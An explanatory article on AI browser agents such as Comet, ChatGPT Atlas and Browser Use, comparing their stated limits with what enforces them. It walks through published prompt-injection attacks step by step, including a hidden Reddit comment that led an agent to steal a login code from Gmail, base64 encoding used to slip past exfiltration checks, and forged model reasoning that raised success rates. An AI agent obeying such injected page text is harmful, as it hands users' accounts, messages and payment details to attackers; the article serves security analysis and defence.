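# What AI browser agents are barred from reaching, and whether injected instructions get past the limits

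## What a browser agent can reach, and how a web page can give it orders

A browser agent is software that uses a large language model to read web pages and to click, type and move between pages at its user's request. People use these agents for tasks such as filling a shopping cart, summarising a long page or finding an email. Examples include Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and the Gemini assistant in Google's Chrome.

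Browser agents do much of their work in accounts where the user is already signed in, so their makers have published lists of what the agents cannot reach. These lists typically include saved passwords, autofill data, files on the computer and installing add-ons. How well each limit protects the user depends on what enforces it, because text on a web page can steer the model and make the agent act for whoever wrote it.

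*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as a loop. A program around the model turns the current page into input, the model returns an action, the program performs the action in the browser, and the new page starts the next round. An agent that works from text receives a version of the DOM, the browser's internal structure of the page, with each element numbered, and the model answers with the number of the button to press. An agent that works from pictures receives a screenshot and answers with screen coordinates. Some agents use both. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) observes that screenshots are meant for people and the DOM for scripts, and that both give little consideration to security. The choice between them can affect which secrets the agent sees, because the DOM can hold text that the screen hides or shows only as dots.

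### Where the agent runs

Some makers build the agent into the browser. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes the usual layout as an ordinary window for web pages and a side panel where the user types a request and the assistant plans and carries out the steps. Comet, Atlas and Gemini in Chrome use this layout. Such an agent can use the user's cookies and signed-in accounts unless the maker keeps them separate.

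An agent can also be an extension, an add-on that runs in an existing browser with permissions the user has granted. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension with permission to access content on every site. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) counts extensions as the most closely integrated type of agent. They can reach the DOM, the open tabs, the active sessions and, depending on permissions, local files.

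Other agents drive a separate browser. If it runs on the user's own machine, it starts without the main browser's cookies and saved logins but can still reach the file system. If it runs on a remote server, as OpenAI's Operator did, it starts without access to any of these. Shapira and colleagues note, however, that Operator let the user sign in during a task and could keep that state for later tasks, so the isolation weakens with use.

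Some desktop AI applications also have a small browser built in, and it can be less secure than the ordinary browser it replaces. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, so it doesn't let pages run commands on the computer or let a local file opened in the browser read the user's other files. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), the makers of five AI coding tools had loosened the restrictions on their built-in browsers so that the assistant could preview a project or read a tab, and the firm Forever Security found a way to escape the browser in all five.

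### What the browser holds, and what a website can see of it

A browser keeps several kinds of private data, and an ordinary website sees very little of it.

| Data | What it consists of | What an ordinary website can read |
|---|---|---|
| Password store | The encrypted collection of saved logins, in the browser or a password manager | Nothing in the store; a password only once it sits in a form on the site's own page |
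| Autofill data | Saved names, addresses and card details | Nothing until they enter a form on the site's own page |
| Cookies and sessions | Small records that sites set, including those that keep a user signed in | Its own cookies, never another site's |
| History | The list of visited pages | Not the list |
| Page content | Text, forms and messages in open tabs | Its own pages, not those of unrelated sites |
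| Local files | Documents and keys on the disk | Only a file the user picks for upload |

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) treats two mechanisms as the foundation of browser security. The sandbox isolates page content from the user's device, and the same-origin policy isolates websites from each other.

*Same Origin Policy*, a page by the web standards body W3C, defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port in an address. The scheme is the "https" part, the host is the site's name, and the port is a number that is usually not shown. Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so the http and https versions of one site are different origins.

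Suppose a user has signed in at bank.com in one tab and opens attacker.com in another, where a script tries to get the user's account balance. The browser compares the two origins and blocks the script from reading the bank's tab. The script cannot read the bank's cookies either, but it can send a request to the bank. W3C explains that, broadly, one origin may send information to another but may not receive information from it, since a ban on sending would also ban links. The browser may attach the user's bank cookies to the request, so the bank's reply can contain the real balance, but the browser withholds that reply from the script. Without this rule, according to PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)*, a malicious site could read the visitor's Gmail and private Facebook messages.

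An agent that may use both tabs can read the attacker's page at one step and act on the bank's page at the next. The browser allows this because the agent has the user's access to both sites. If text on the attacker's page can direct the agent, the attacker can still get the balance by having the agent read it at the bank and type it into a form on the attacker's page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's central point is that the protection between the two sites is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to such text.

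An attacker doesn't need to own a page to put instructions on it. Iqbal cites measurements that found third-party content on 92% of pages, and advertisements, reviews and comments can all carry instructions. Sites have long defended against hostile scripts in such places by removing executable code from what visitors post. Plain sentences pass through that filter because they are harmless to a browser.

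### One stream of text

Injected instructions are text that an attacker places in a page, email, invitation or file, and that the agent reads and obeys as if it came from the user. The technical term is indirect prompt injection. The attacker does not need direct access to the user's computer or account. If the agent looks at screenshots, the text can also be inside an image.

A language model can obey a stranger's text because it has no separate channel for data that it never treats as instructions. This makes the usual comparison with SQL injection misleading. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this completely by passing the visitor's input through a channel that the database never treats as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National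 Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. He thinks the flaw may never have a complete fix.

The user's request, the text of the web page and the model's own earlier reasoning all reach the model as one sequence. Developers put tags around each part to show where it came from, but the tags have little effect on how the model identifies the source. To measure this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to detect the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the passages of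 model reasoning registered as the model's own reasoning at 85% on average. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. The model was identifying its reasoning by the style of the text, which an attacker can control.

In the same paper, the researchers asked agents to summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model but one. When they added forged reasoning that imitated the model's own, the rates rose to 56–70%. The models date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the contrast shows that models had learned to resist the familiar form of the attack and were vulnerable again when its style changed.

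An injected note can work without looking like an attack. Hossen built a test site where an agent was asked only to summarise a page. The page carried a two-sentence note, worded like an office reminder, that an access review was holding up the work, with a link to the review. The agent followed the link and pressed the button that gave an outside program access to the user's account. In a second scenario, the agent registered an address to receive the account's billing events. With no defence, the agent completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs, on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. With a harmless note on the page instead, the agent did this in none of 92 runs. The test server didn't ask for a fresh login or second confirmation, as many real services would, so the 73 out of 73 result probably overstates the danger on real sites.

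Computer scientists have long called this structure a confused deputy. In the original case, which Hossen retells from Hardy, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. A browser agent is in a similar position. The user's signed-in accounts supply the authority, the web page supplies the target, and nothing checks that the authority was meant for that target.

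### One login in three stages

Lists of limits often include "passwords" as if a password were a single item stored in one place. Suppose a user has saved a webmail login and asks an agent to find an invoice in that account.

At the start, the password is in the password store. A website's scripts cannot open the store, and neither can an agent that has no tool for it. According to OpenAI's help page for Atlas, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the agent cannot "access saved passwords, or use autofill data". At this stage, "access saved passwords" has the meaning a reader would expect, and the agent cannot look through the saved passwords and copy them.

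*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes how a password manager fills in a login form. The manager detects the form and offers the matching login, the user selects it, and the manager writes the password into the form field. The password is then in the DOM as readable text, and any script running on the page can take it. The dots hide the password only on the screen, so an agent that works from screenshots sees dots, but one that reads the DOM may see the password. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found agents that did.

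On a strict reading, "cannot access saved passwords" does not cover a password already filled into a field, because the agent is then reading the page, not the password store. The wording about autofill helps somewhat, since an agent that cannot trigger autofill cannot put the password in the field itself. But the user may have filled the form before handing over, or the browser may fill it unasked. *Browsers need to change how autofill works*, an undated blog post on varun.ch, reports that Chrome and Firefox fill password fields as soon as the page loads, whereas Safari waits for the user. The sentence on the help page does not establish whether an agent's browser suppresses this while the agent is working.

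Once the user submits the form, the mail site checks the password and sets a cookie that keeps the user signed in. This signed-in state is called a session. The browser sends the cookie with each later request, and the site treats the request as the user's without needing the password again. The agent can look for the invoice, but it can also read every other message and send mail in the user's name. The limit "Cannot access saved passwords" covers none of this, however strictly the maker enforces it. In its instructions for moving away from Atlas, which it closed in August 2026, OpenAI tells organisations to remind users that cookie and session files are sensitive data.

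A logged-in session is often more useful to an attacker than a password. The access grant in Hossen's test needed no password, and such a grant lasts after the agent has finished. Critics of these products also confuse the stages. Chalhoub, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), warned that an attacker could use an agent to take a user's emails, steal Facebook messages or extract all of the user's passwords. Taking emails and messages requires only a session, but extracting all the passwords would require access to the password store, which is much harder if the agent has no way into it.

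### What enforces a limit

The word "cannot" on a product page may refer to any of six arrangements. Some are hard limits, which code enforces whatever the model decides. Others are model guardrails, which work only as long as the model behaves as its makers trained or told it to.

The simplest hard limit is to withhold a tool from the agent. In the version of Firefox's AI Mode that Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined, the model received page text only when the user pressed a button for a summary, and it could not click or type. Deceiving such a model could do little more than produce a bad summary. But withholding a tool doesn't work if another tool can do the same job. For example, an agent that can run its own scripts in a page doesn't need a special tool to read a password field.

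Where the tool exists, code can inspect each action and block it. Hossen compared this with telling the model the rule. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 access-grant attacks still succeeded. The other defence was a check at the service that compared each request with a list of what the task allowed, fixed before the agent started. The agents still fell for the note and sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs. The service rejected all 70, and it allowed every request in the 73 control runs whose task did name the action. Such a check works even when the model is deceived, but someone has to translate the user's request into the list, and the service's operator has to agree to use it.

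Limits enforced in code can also have gaps. Help Net Security reports that Claude Desktop and the code editor VS Code confined a local page to its project folder but did not apply the check to background scripts the page could launch, so those scripts could read any file on the machine. Google's Chrome adds a second model that judges the agent's proposed actions. Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* describes this model as seeing only metadata about the action. Page text therefore does not reach it directly, which makes it harder to deceive than the acting model, but it is still a model and can misjudge an action.

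A third arrangement gives the secret to another component. Gautam and colleagues built a design into Firefox, based on an older proposal by Stock and Johns, that puts a random dummy value into the password field. The browser swaps in the real password just before sending the request, after checking that the request goes to the right origin and that the dummy is in the expected field. This worked on 97% of the 573 sites they tried. They designed it to protect against hostile scripts and extensions, but an agent reading the page would also find only the dummy. Applied to agents, the design would allow a hidden sign-in, where the site receives the credentials and the model never sees them. The password stays safe even if the model is deceived, but the session that follows is as exposed as any other.

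Running the agent in a separate session addresses that exposure. OpenAI states that in Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent doesn't use existing cookies and isn't signed in to any of the user's accounts without specific approval. Separate and remote browsers provide much the same protection because they start without the user's cookies or logins. A deceived agent can still act foolishly on public pages and leak whatever the user typed into the request, but it can't open the user's email. The protection ends for each account the user signs in to, and many of the tasks people want done require signing in.

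User confirmation is harder to classify. If code forces a pause before every payment, the pause happens even when the model has been deceived. If the model decides when to ask, a deceived model may not ask. The Atlas help page, in Willison's copy, says that ChatGPT "is trained to ask" before many important actions, which describes a guardrail. Even a forced pause helps only if the user reads the prompt. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which users failed to notice warnings and grew careless with repeated prompts. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that developers who see a trust prompt in an AI tool just accept it, because the tool is unusable otherwise. A confirmation inside a web page gives no protection if the agent can press the button itself, as it did in Hossen's test.

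The last kind of limit is training or instructing the model to refuse. It is the only one that necessarily fails once the model has been deceived, because the deceived model is also the one that has to refuse. It is still worth having. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) concludes that defences which try to recognise attacks usually make them less likely to succeed without removing any class of attack, and that even a small failure rate is too high for an agent with access to email or banking. A refusal can also be hard to distinguish from a hard limit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not always determine whether an agent that left a password field empty lacked the tool to fill it or had declined to use it. The difference matters because a better-written injection might get past a refusal but could not supply a missing tool.

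## Summer 2025: the first agents act with the user's full access

Perplexity, the AI search company, launched its AI browser, Comet, on 9 July 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it went first to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan and to people on a waiting list. Most desktop users had to wait until October. Perplexity told reporters that Comet's assistant could summarise emails and calendar events and manage tabs (BusinessGhana, *Perplexity launches Comet an AI powered web browser*).

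Earlier agents had mostly run on their makers' servers and, according to Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, could not see the pages behind a user's logins, but Comet's assistant could. Anthropic followed on 26 August with Claude for Chrome, a preview for 1,000 subscribers, and released the attack rates it had measured at the same time.

### What Perplexity said about passwords

Perplexity does not appear to have published a list that summer of what Comet's assistant could not reach. It advertised "enterprise-grade security", a phrase that OODA Loop's *Perplexity’s AI-powered Comet browser has a vulnerability* took as a warning sign. According to a company FAQ summarised in Gend's *Perplexity Comet Security*, passwords and payment details stay in a secure vault on the user's device, not on Perplexity's servers. That protects them if someone breaks into the servers, but an assistant on the same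 device might still be able to have the browser fill them in.

The password manager 1Password made a stronger promise when it became Comet's first security partner in September. In a forum reply, a 1Password employee wrote that neither Perplexity nor Comet had access to users' encrypted vaults. That statement was about the password store, but the extension also filled usernames, passwords and login codes into web pages, where a filled password sits in the DOM. In its announcement, 1Password acknowledged that an AI asked to do a task in someone's email or bank account would need access to that account.

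PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Perplexity required users to let it view their screen, send email, read their contacts and change their calendar before Comet's advanced features would work.

Perplexity also knew before the launch what a hostile page could do with such access. It had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet in April 2025, and the firm published its results the following February. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several exploits in which the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page and the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. In one exploit, the attacker wrote on the page that the article came in three parts, which the agent had to fetch and combine. The address of the first part redirected to Gmail.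 The agent collected the emails as if they were part of the article and put them into the address of its next request, which went to the attacker.

Another exploit contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it, so its refusal depended on details unrelated to the danger. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company close these gaps before launch.

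### A Reddit comment takes over an account

On 25 July, sixteen days after the launch, the browser maker Brave reported a new attack of the same kind to Perplexity. Its engineer Artem Chaikin had found it while comparing Comet with an agent that Brave was building. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, set out how the demonstration worked:

1. A user opened a post on Reddit. One of the comments contained instructions for the agent, hidden behind the site's spoiler tag.
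2. The user clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. The user did nothing more after this.
3. The assistant read the comment along with the rest of the page and followed the instructions. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
4. It then opened Perplexity's login page with an extra dot after the host name. A browser treats that as a different site, so the existing sign-in did not apply, and the agent could request a login code for the email address.
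5. Perplexity emailed a one-time code. The agent opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read it.
6. The agent posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. With these, the attacker could sign in to the user's Perplexity account.

The agent used sessions at Perplexity to find the address, at Gmail to read the code and presumably at Reddit to post the reply. It never opened a password store, and this login used an emailed code, so there was no password to steal. A rule against reading saved passwords would not have stopped the attack. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib mention saved passwords as a possible target of injected instructions, but the demonstration did not test this. Attacks on Comet that reached a password vault came only in early 2026.

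The same-origin policy did not help either, because the agent acted with the user's permissions on every site. Access to email is especially valuable to an attacker because many other services send login codes and password resets there.

Brave published a demonstration but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would have worked. Brave also had a commercial interest in exposing a rival's faults. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days and changed the product, so the finding is hard to dismiss as a competitor's exaggeration.

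Perplexity first tried to fix the vulnerability on 27 July, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. Brave's test on 13 August suggested that the vulnerability was closed, and Brave published the details a week later. Further testing after publication showed that Comet was still open to this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." Both companies may have been right, because a patch can stop one demonstrated attack but still let through an instruction that is worded or hidden differently.

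Brave proposed four changes, which would have protected the user to very different degrees. The first was to separate the user's request from the page's text when sending both to the model. This would make the attack harder, but Chaikin and Kaul Sahib warned that the model's output would still be unsafe once it had read the page, so they also wanted an independent check of each proposed action against the request. Summarizing a page doesn't require opening Gmail, so a good check could have stopped the attack at that step. The third proposal was to ask the user before any sensitive step, such as sending an email. In this attack, asking would have helped only if the sensitive steps included reading a login code or posting a comment.

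The last proposal was to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and give the agent only the permissions the task needs. An agent that only summarises pages doesn't need the user's email session. Without that session, the agent couldn't have found the code even if it had obeyed the comment.

A week after Brave's publication, the security firm LayerX reported another attack on Comet. The attacker put instructions in the address of a link, and clicking the link passed them to the assistant. The assistant then took data from the user's connected email and calendar and sent it to an outside server. Comet checked outgoing data, but the instructions told the assistant to encode the data as base64 first, which rewrites it as ordinary letters and digits. This was enough to evade the checks, according to the account that Schneier (2025) reproduces in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*.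 LayerX said that Perplexity saw "no security impact" and marked the report as not applicable.

### Saved card details at a fake shop

In August, the security company Guardio produced evidence that the agent could use autofill, which Brave's demonstration and LayerX's report had left unsettled. Its test involved no injected instructions. The researchers used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked the assistant to buy an Apple Watch. Guardio's *Scamlexity* reports that the assistant found the watch, put it in the cart and completed the order without asking for confirmation, using the saved address and card details "from the browser's auto-fill database".

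Comet did not pay every time. In some runs it refused, and in others it left the checkout to the user. Guardio does not say how often each happened. The Hacker News' *Experts Find AI Browsers Can Be Tricked* (2025) reports that the browser handed over the checkout only occasionally, but that doesn't show how often it paid.

By contrast, iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes Comet as refusing to fill in personal or payment details or to finalise a purchase. In the outlet's own test, Comet filled a cart but would not check out. A model guardrail could explain both results, since a model can refuse in one run and comply in the next. A hard limit on autofill is a less likely explanation, because it would have blocked all of Guardio's purchases. The product may also have changed between the tests, or the browser may have filled the fields itself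 once the agent reached the form. Whatever the explanation, saved card details reached a fraudulent site while the agent was in control.

The test does not show that the agent could read the saved data or extract saved passwords. Card details and postal addresses are easier to misdirect than passwords because they are meant for use at any shop, so the browser has no specific site to match them to. A password manager offers a login only on the site it belongs to, so a fake shop at a new web address would not normally receive the user's Walmart password.

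Guardio's second test shows how an agent can weaken this protection for passwords. The researchers sent a fake Wells Fargo email that linked to a real phishing page. Comet listed the email as a task, opened the link, asked the user to enter their bank login and helped with the form. A password manager doesn't fill in a login on an unfamiliar site, which normally serves as a warning, but here the user's own assistant had presented the page as the bank's.

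Only the third test used injected instructions. A message that appeared to come from a doctor's office led the agent to a page with a captcha, a check meant to tell people from programs. According to Guardio, Comet was supposed to stop at a captcha and let the user solve it. Invisible text on the page described this one as a special version that an AI could solve by clicking a button. The agent clicked the button, which downloaded a file to the user's disk. The file was harmless and the test did not involve running it, but the injected text had led the agent to break the rule about captchas.

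### Browser Use and the password the model never saw

Outsiders could only infer from how Comet acted which of its limits were enforced in code and which depended on the model's behaviour. The source code of Browser Use, a popular toolkit for building browser agents, was public. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) had inspected that code in May, two months before Comet's launch, and found two protections that failed for different reasons.

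Their threat model divides an agent into seven layers: the language model, the data it takes in, the agent program, the machines it runs on, its logs, its security controls and the other agents it works with. They use these layers to trace how a piece of hostile text enters with the page data, changes the model's decision and becomes a command, which the program carries out in a browser that may hold cookies and keys. The threat model also covers leaks that need no attacker. In one example, the agent fills in a card number at a bank, the logging system saves a screenshot, and every engineer with access to the logs can see the number.

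Browser Use let a developer list the domains that the agent could visit. The list was designed as a hard limit, with code comparing each address against it before opening the page. But a web address can include a username and password, separated by a colon, before the host name, and the code treated everything before the first colon as the domain. If the list allowed example.com, an attacker could write "example.com" as the username and put a different host after the password. The address would pass the check, and the browser would open the other host, which could be a private service on the user's own machine. If the developer supplied no list, the code allowed every address.

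Mudryi and colleagues found the flaw, publicly listed as CVE-2025-47241, in version 0.1.44 and rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It came from an ordinary programming error, which the developers corrected in version 0.1.45.

The second failure concerned passwords that the user had given the agent for a task. In an early form of hidden sign-in, Browser Use showed the model only placeholders for these passwords, such as "x_password". When the model wrote a placeholder into an action, the program replaced it with the real password just before carrying the action out.

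To test it, the researchers gave an agent running on GPT-4o a made-up login and asked it to read the issues in a GitHub project. One issue contained instructions to visit another site and submit all the placeholders there. The model followed them, and the program replaced the placeholders with the real values, so the attacker received the login even though the model never saw it.

Browser Use lacked a check on the destination like the one in the Firefox design by Gautam and colleagues. The code shows that it replaced the placeholder wherever the model sent it, so deceiving the model was enough to cause the leak. Mudryi and colleagues scored this leak at 8.8 and reported a fix only for the domain check. They demonstrated the leak but did not measure how often it would succeed.

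### How opinions had changed by the autumn

Brave's researchers found a vulnerability in one product and soon found others. In October, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers" in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. They had hidden instructions in an image as faint blue text on yellow, and Comet followed them when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. A filter for the page's text would miss instructions hidden this way. In another browser, Fellou, a user could ask the assistant to open a page without requesting a summary, and the browser would still send the page's text to the model, which could then follow instructions in it.

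The attacks reinforced the views of critics who had expected them. Willison wrote that he remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole", partly because of how easy the October demonstrations were. In November, Schneier, a security technologist, repeated his argument that blocking prompt injection as a class requires new fundamental science.

The change was clearest in Perplexity's public statements. In August the company had described a vulnerability as fixed. On 22 October, the day after Brave's second publication, Perplexity's security team called malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry". ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports that the assistant now also needed the user's explicit permission before logging in or completing a purchase. If enforced in software, that rule would have stopped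 the payment at Guardio's fake shop, but it would not necessarily have kept the agent from reading a code in an inbox that was already open.

Brave's recommendations may also have influenced the next major product, ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI launched on 21 October. Kaul Sahib claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of them. This is his own account, but Atlas's logged-out mode resembles the separation Brave asked for in August.

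## October to December 2025: ChatGPT Atlas states what its agent cannot do

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas for macOS on 21 October 2025. The browser was free, but agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types for the user, was a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. Perplexity seems to have launched Comet without a list of what its assistant could not reach, but OpenAI published two versions of such a list for Atlas on launch day.

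### Two lists from the same day

In the 21 October entry of its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, OpenAI says the agent cannot run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It also cannot access the computer's other apps or files, read or add to ChatGPT memories, or use saved passwords or autofill data. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), has a shorter list that omits memories, passwords and autofill, but it adds that the agent pauses on sensitive sites such as banks. The help page on agent mode, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, repeats the shorter list almost word for word.

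| Limit or control | Release notes, 21 October 2025 | Launch post, 21 October 2025 | Agent help page, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No running code, downloads or extension installs | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| No other apps or file system | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| No ChatGPT memories | Listed | Absent | Absent |
| No saved passwords or autofill data | Listed | Absent | Absent |
| Pause on sensitive sites | Absent | Listed | Listed |
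| Logged-out mode | Listed | Listed | Listed |

The first and last columns differ on passwords because their wordings come from two different pages. On launch day, Willison (2025), in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted a passage that names passwords and autofill, and he called its source "the help page". But his quotation matches the release notes, including a grammatical slip, and those notes still had the full list in July 2026. OpenAI may have edited the agent help page before June 2026, but there is no sign that it withdrew its promise about passwords.

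A week after the launch, OpenAI was still citing controls against the use of autofill data, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025). However, the help page left out the limit on saved passwords, and the release notes left out the pause.

### What the limits block

The ban on running code stops an injected instruction from making the agent run an attacker's script in a page. Such a script could read a filled password field, so the ban also reinforces the limit on passwords. It does not affect the scripts that a website runs for every visitor. As worded, it also does not cover code that the agent types into an online programming tool to run on the tool's servers.

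In Guardio's captcha test on Comet, a deceived agent clicked a button and saved a file to the user's disk. Atlas's ban on downloads would have prevented the agent from saving the file, but a deceived Atlas agent could still show the user a harmful link and recommend it.

An extension can keep its access to the user's pages long after the task that installed it, so an attacker would gain a lot by getting the agent to install one. The limit stops the agent from installing extensions but does not apply to those the user has installed. From 18 November, new users could import extensions from their old browser. An extension can also deceive the user without going through the agent. SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* reports that the security firm SquareX built a malicious extension that imitated the assistant side panel in Comet, then repeated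 the attack on Atlas.

The agent cannot access other apps or the file system, so it cannot open a mail program or a folder of tax returns on the computer. But many people keep the same messages and documents online, and the agent can reach those through a tab where the user is signed in to a service such as Google Drive.

ChatGPT memories are notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. If the agent could read them, a hostile page could try to extract personal details. If it could write them, the risk would be worse, because an instruction saved as a memory might affect later conversations, after the user had closed the page it came from. The limit bars the agent from doing either. Atlas also had a separate store, called browser memories, for facts drawn from pages the user has visited. OpenAI tells users that the agent can use these if they have turned the feature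 on.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* page on data controls and privacy describes filters designed to keep government IDs, bank account numbers, login details, addresses and medical records out of browser memories. Its examples of what the memories do keep include a planned trip to Big Sur and the shops where a user looks for tea. Leaking such details would be much less dangerous than leaking a password, but a user who reads that the agent "cannot read ChatGPT memories" might think it knows nothing about their past browsing.

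The release notes also list, among the agent's "boundaries", that pages it visits do not go into the browsing history. This keeps the user's history tidy but doesn't restrict the agent. It also means the user can't check the history to find out where a deceived agent went.

### The passwords were in the browser

OpenAI encouraged new users to import their saved passwords into Atlas. Its *Setting up the Atlas browser* explains how to do this from Chrome. The user grants access to Keychain, the Mac's store for secrets, and Atlas imports the logins. Atlas had its own password manager, which could also save passkeys, and an OpenAI help page describes a setting for storing payment cards. The browser therefore held the data that OpenAI had barred its agent from using. When OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026, it had to explain in *Web browsing settings on ChatGPT Atlas* what users should do about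 the passwords saved there.

The shared keychain worried some critics at launch. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, wrote that attackers targeting the agent could exploit the keychain. George Chalhoub of University College London told her that people could easily import all their passwords without realising what they were sharing. Neither described a way for the agent to open the password manager, which the stated limit should prevent if it works.

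A more likely weakness is that the browser might fill in a password by itself. OpenAI says a setting called "Sign in automatically" determines whether Atlas asks for confirmation before it fills in credentials. If a user has let Atlas do this without asking, an injected instruction could send the agent to the user's webmail, where the browser would fill in the login form and the agent would submit it. The attacker would then benefit from the password even though the agent never looked in the password store. OpenAI may have switched off automatic filling during agent tasks, but it doesn't mention doing so in the release notes or the help pages on setup and agent mode.

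Many websites let people sign in through an account they hold elsewhere, such as Google, and Atlas had a setting to do this automatically on sites where the user had done it before. An agent that can press a "Sign in with" button may be able to enter these sites without using saved passwords or autofill. In January 2026, OpenAI also let users import cookies from Chrome, so some could start using Atlas already signed in to their accounts.

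### What OpenAI left unexplained

OpenAI's launch post, release notes and help pages list the limits but do not describe what enforces them. The use of "cannot" for the limits and "trained to ask" for the confirmation requests suggests that OpenAI regarded the limits as firmer, but it does not prove that code enforces them.

Several of the limits would be easy to enforce in code. An agent that can only click and type in web pages has no tool for reading the disk, and a browser can refuse any download that begins during an agent task. The browser could also prevent the agent from opening the password manager's internal address. Autofill is harder to block because the browser puts the saved data into the page where the agent is working. To enforce that limit fully, OpenAI would have to stop the browser from filling forms while the agent is in control, or hide the filled fields from the agent.

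The attacks published in the first week do not show whether injected instructions can get past the agent's limits. None of those described below made the agent read a saved password, download a file or install an extension, but the people who published them do not appear to have tried.

### Logged-out mode

Most of the limits don't keep the agent out of the user's online accounts. The agent normally works in the user's current browsing session and can act on any site where the user is signed in. Logged-out mode removes that access by starting the agent without the existing cookies. If a task needs one account, the user can approve a sign-in to that site alone. In Brave's attack on Comet, logged-out mode would have stopped the agent at Gmail's login page, even if it had followed the instructions in the Reddit comment.

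Logged-out mode withholds the user's cookies from the agent. According to the release notes, the agent has no access to saved passwords in either mode. Descriptions of logged-out mode sometimes confuse sessions with passwords. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described it as letting the agent act without access to the user's "credentials". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that it let people use the browser without sharing passwords.

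In logged-out mode, the agent can still lead the user to a fraudulent page and ask them to log in. The help page doesn't make clear whether the agent can use browser memories in this mode.

Stuckey recommended logged-out mode whenever a task didn't require the user's accounts, and logged-in mode for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". But even a trustworthy site can contain text from strangers. Anyone can send a Gmail user an email, or share a Google Doc, that contains injected instructions. Researchers demonstrated a cross-origin attack on Atlas in the first half of 2026.

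Atlas also let users hide individual sites from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar. OpenAI states that ChatGPT can't view a page's content when the switch is off. OpenAI's privacy page describes the effect only on chat responses and browser memories, and refers readers elsewhere for controls on the agent. If the switch also applies to the agent, a user could hide their bank and email while leaving other accounts available.

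### The pause on sensitive sites

Atlas was supposed to make sure that the user was watching when the agent was on certain sensitive sites. OpenAI's published example was financial institutions. Stuckey called this feature "Watch Mode" and said that Atlas would alert the user to the nature of the site and pause the agent if the user moved away from the tab.

The day after the launch, Simon Willison tested Watch Mode on GitHub and an online banking site. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that neither site seemed to trigger it and that the agent continued to navigate after he had switched to another application. This was one person's informal test. OpenAI wrote of "specific" sensitive sites, so his bank may not have been among them. Atlas may also have treated the tab as active because he had left the browser without changing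 tabs. If so, Watch Mode would not pause the agent while a user was reading something in another application.

Even when the pause works, the user still has to notice something wrong and stop the agent in time. Watching is also tedious. In *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Tangermann mentions the agent taking ten minutes to put three items in an Amazon cart. Willison compared Watch Mode to a driver-assistance system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and wanted to see it working before he considered it a real protection.

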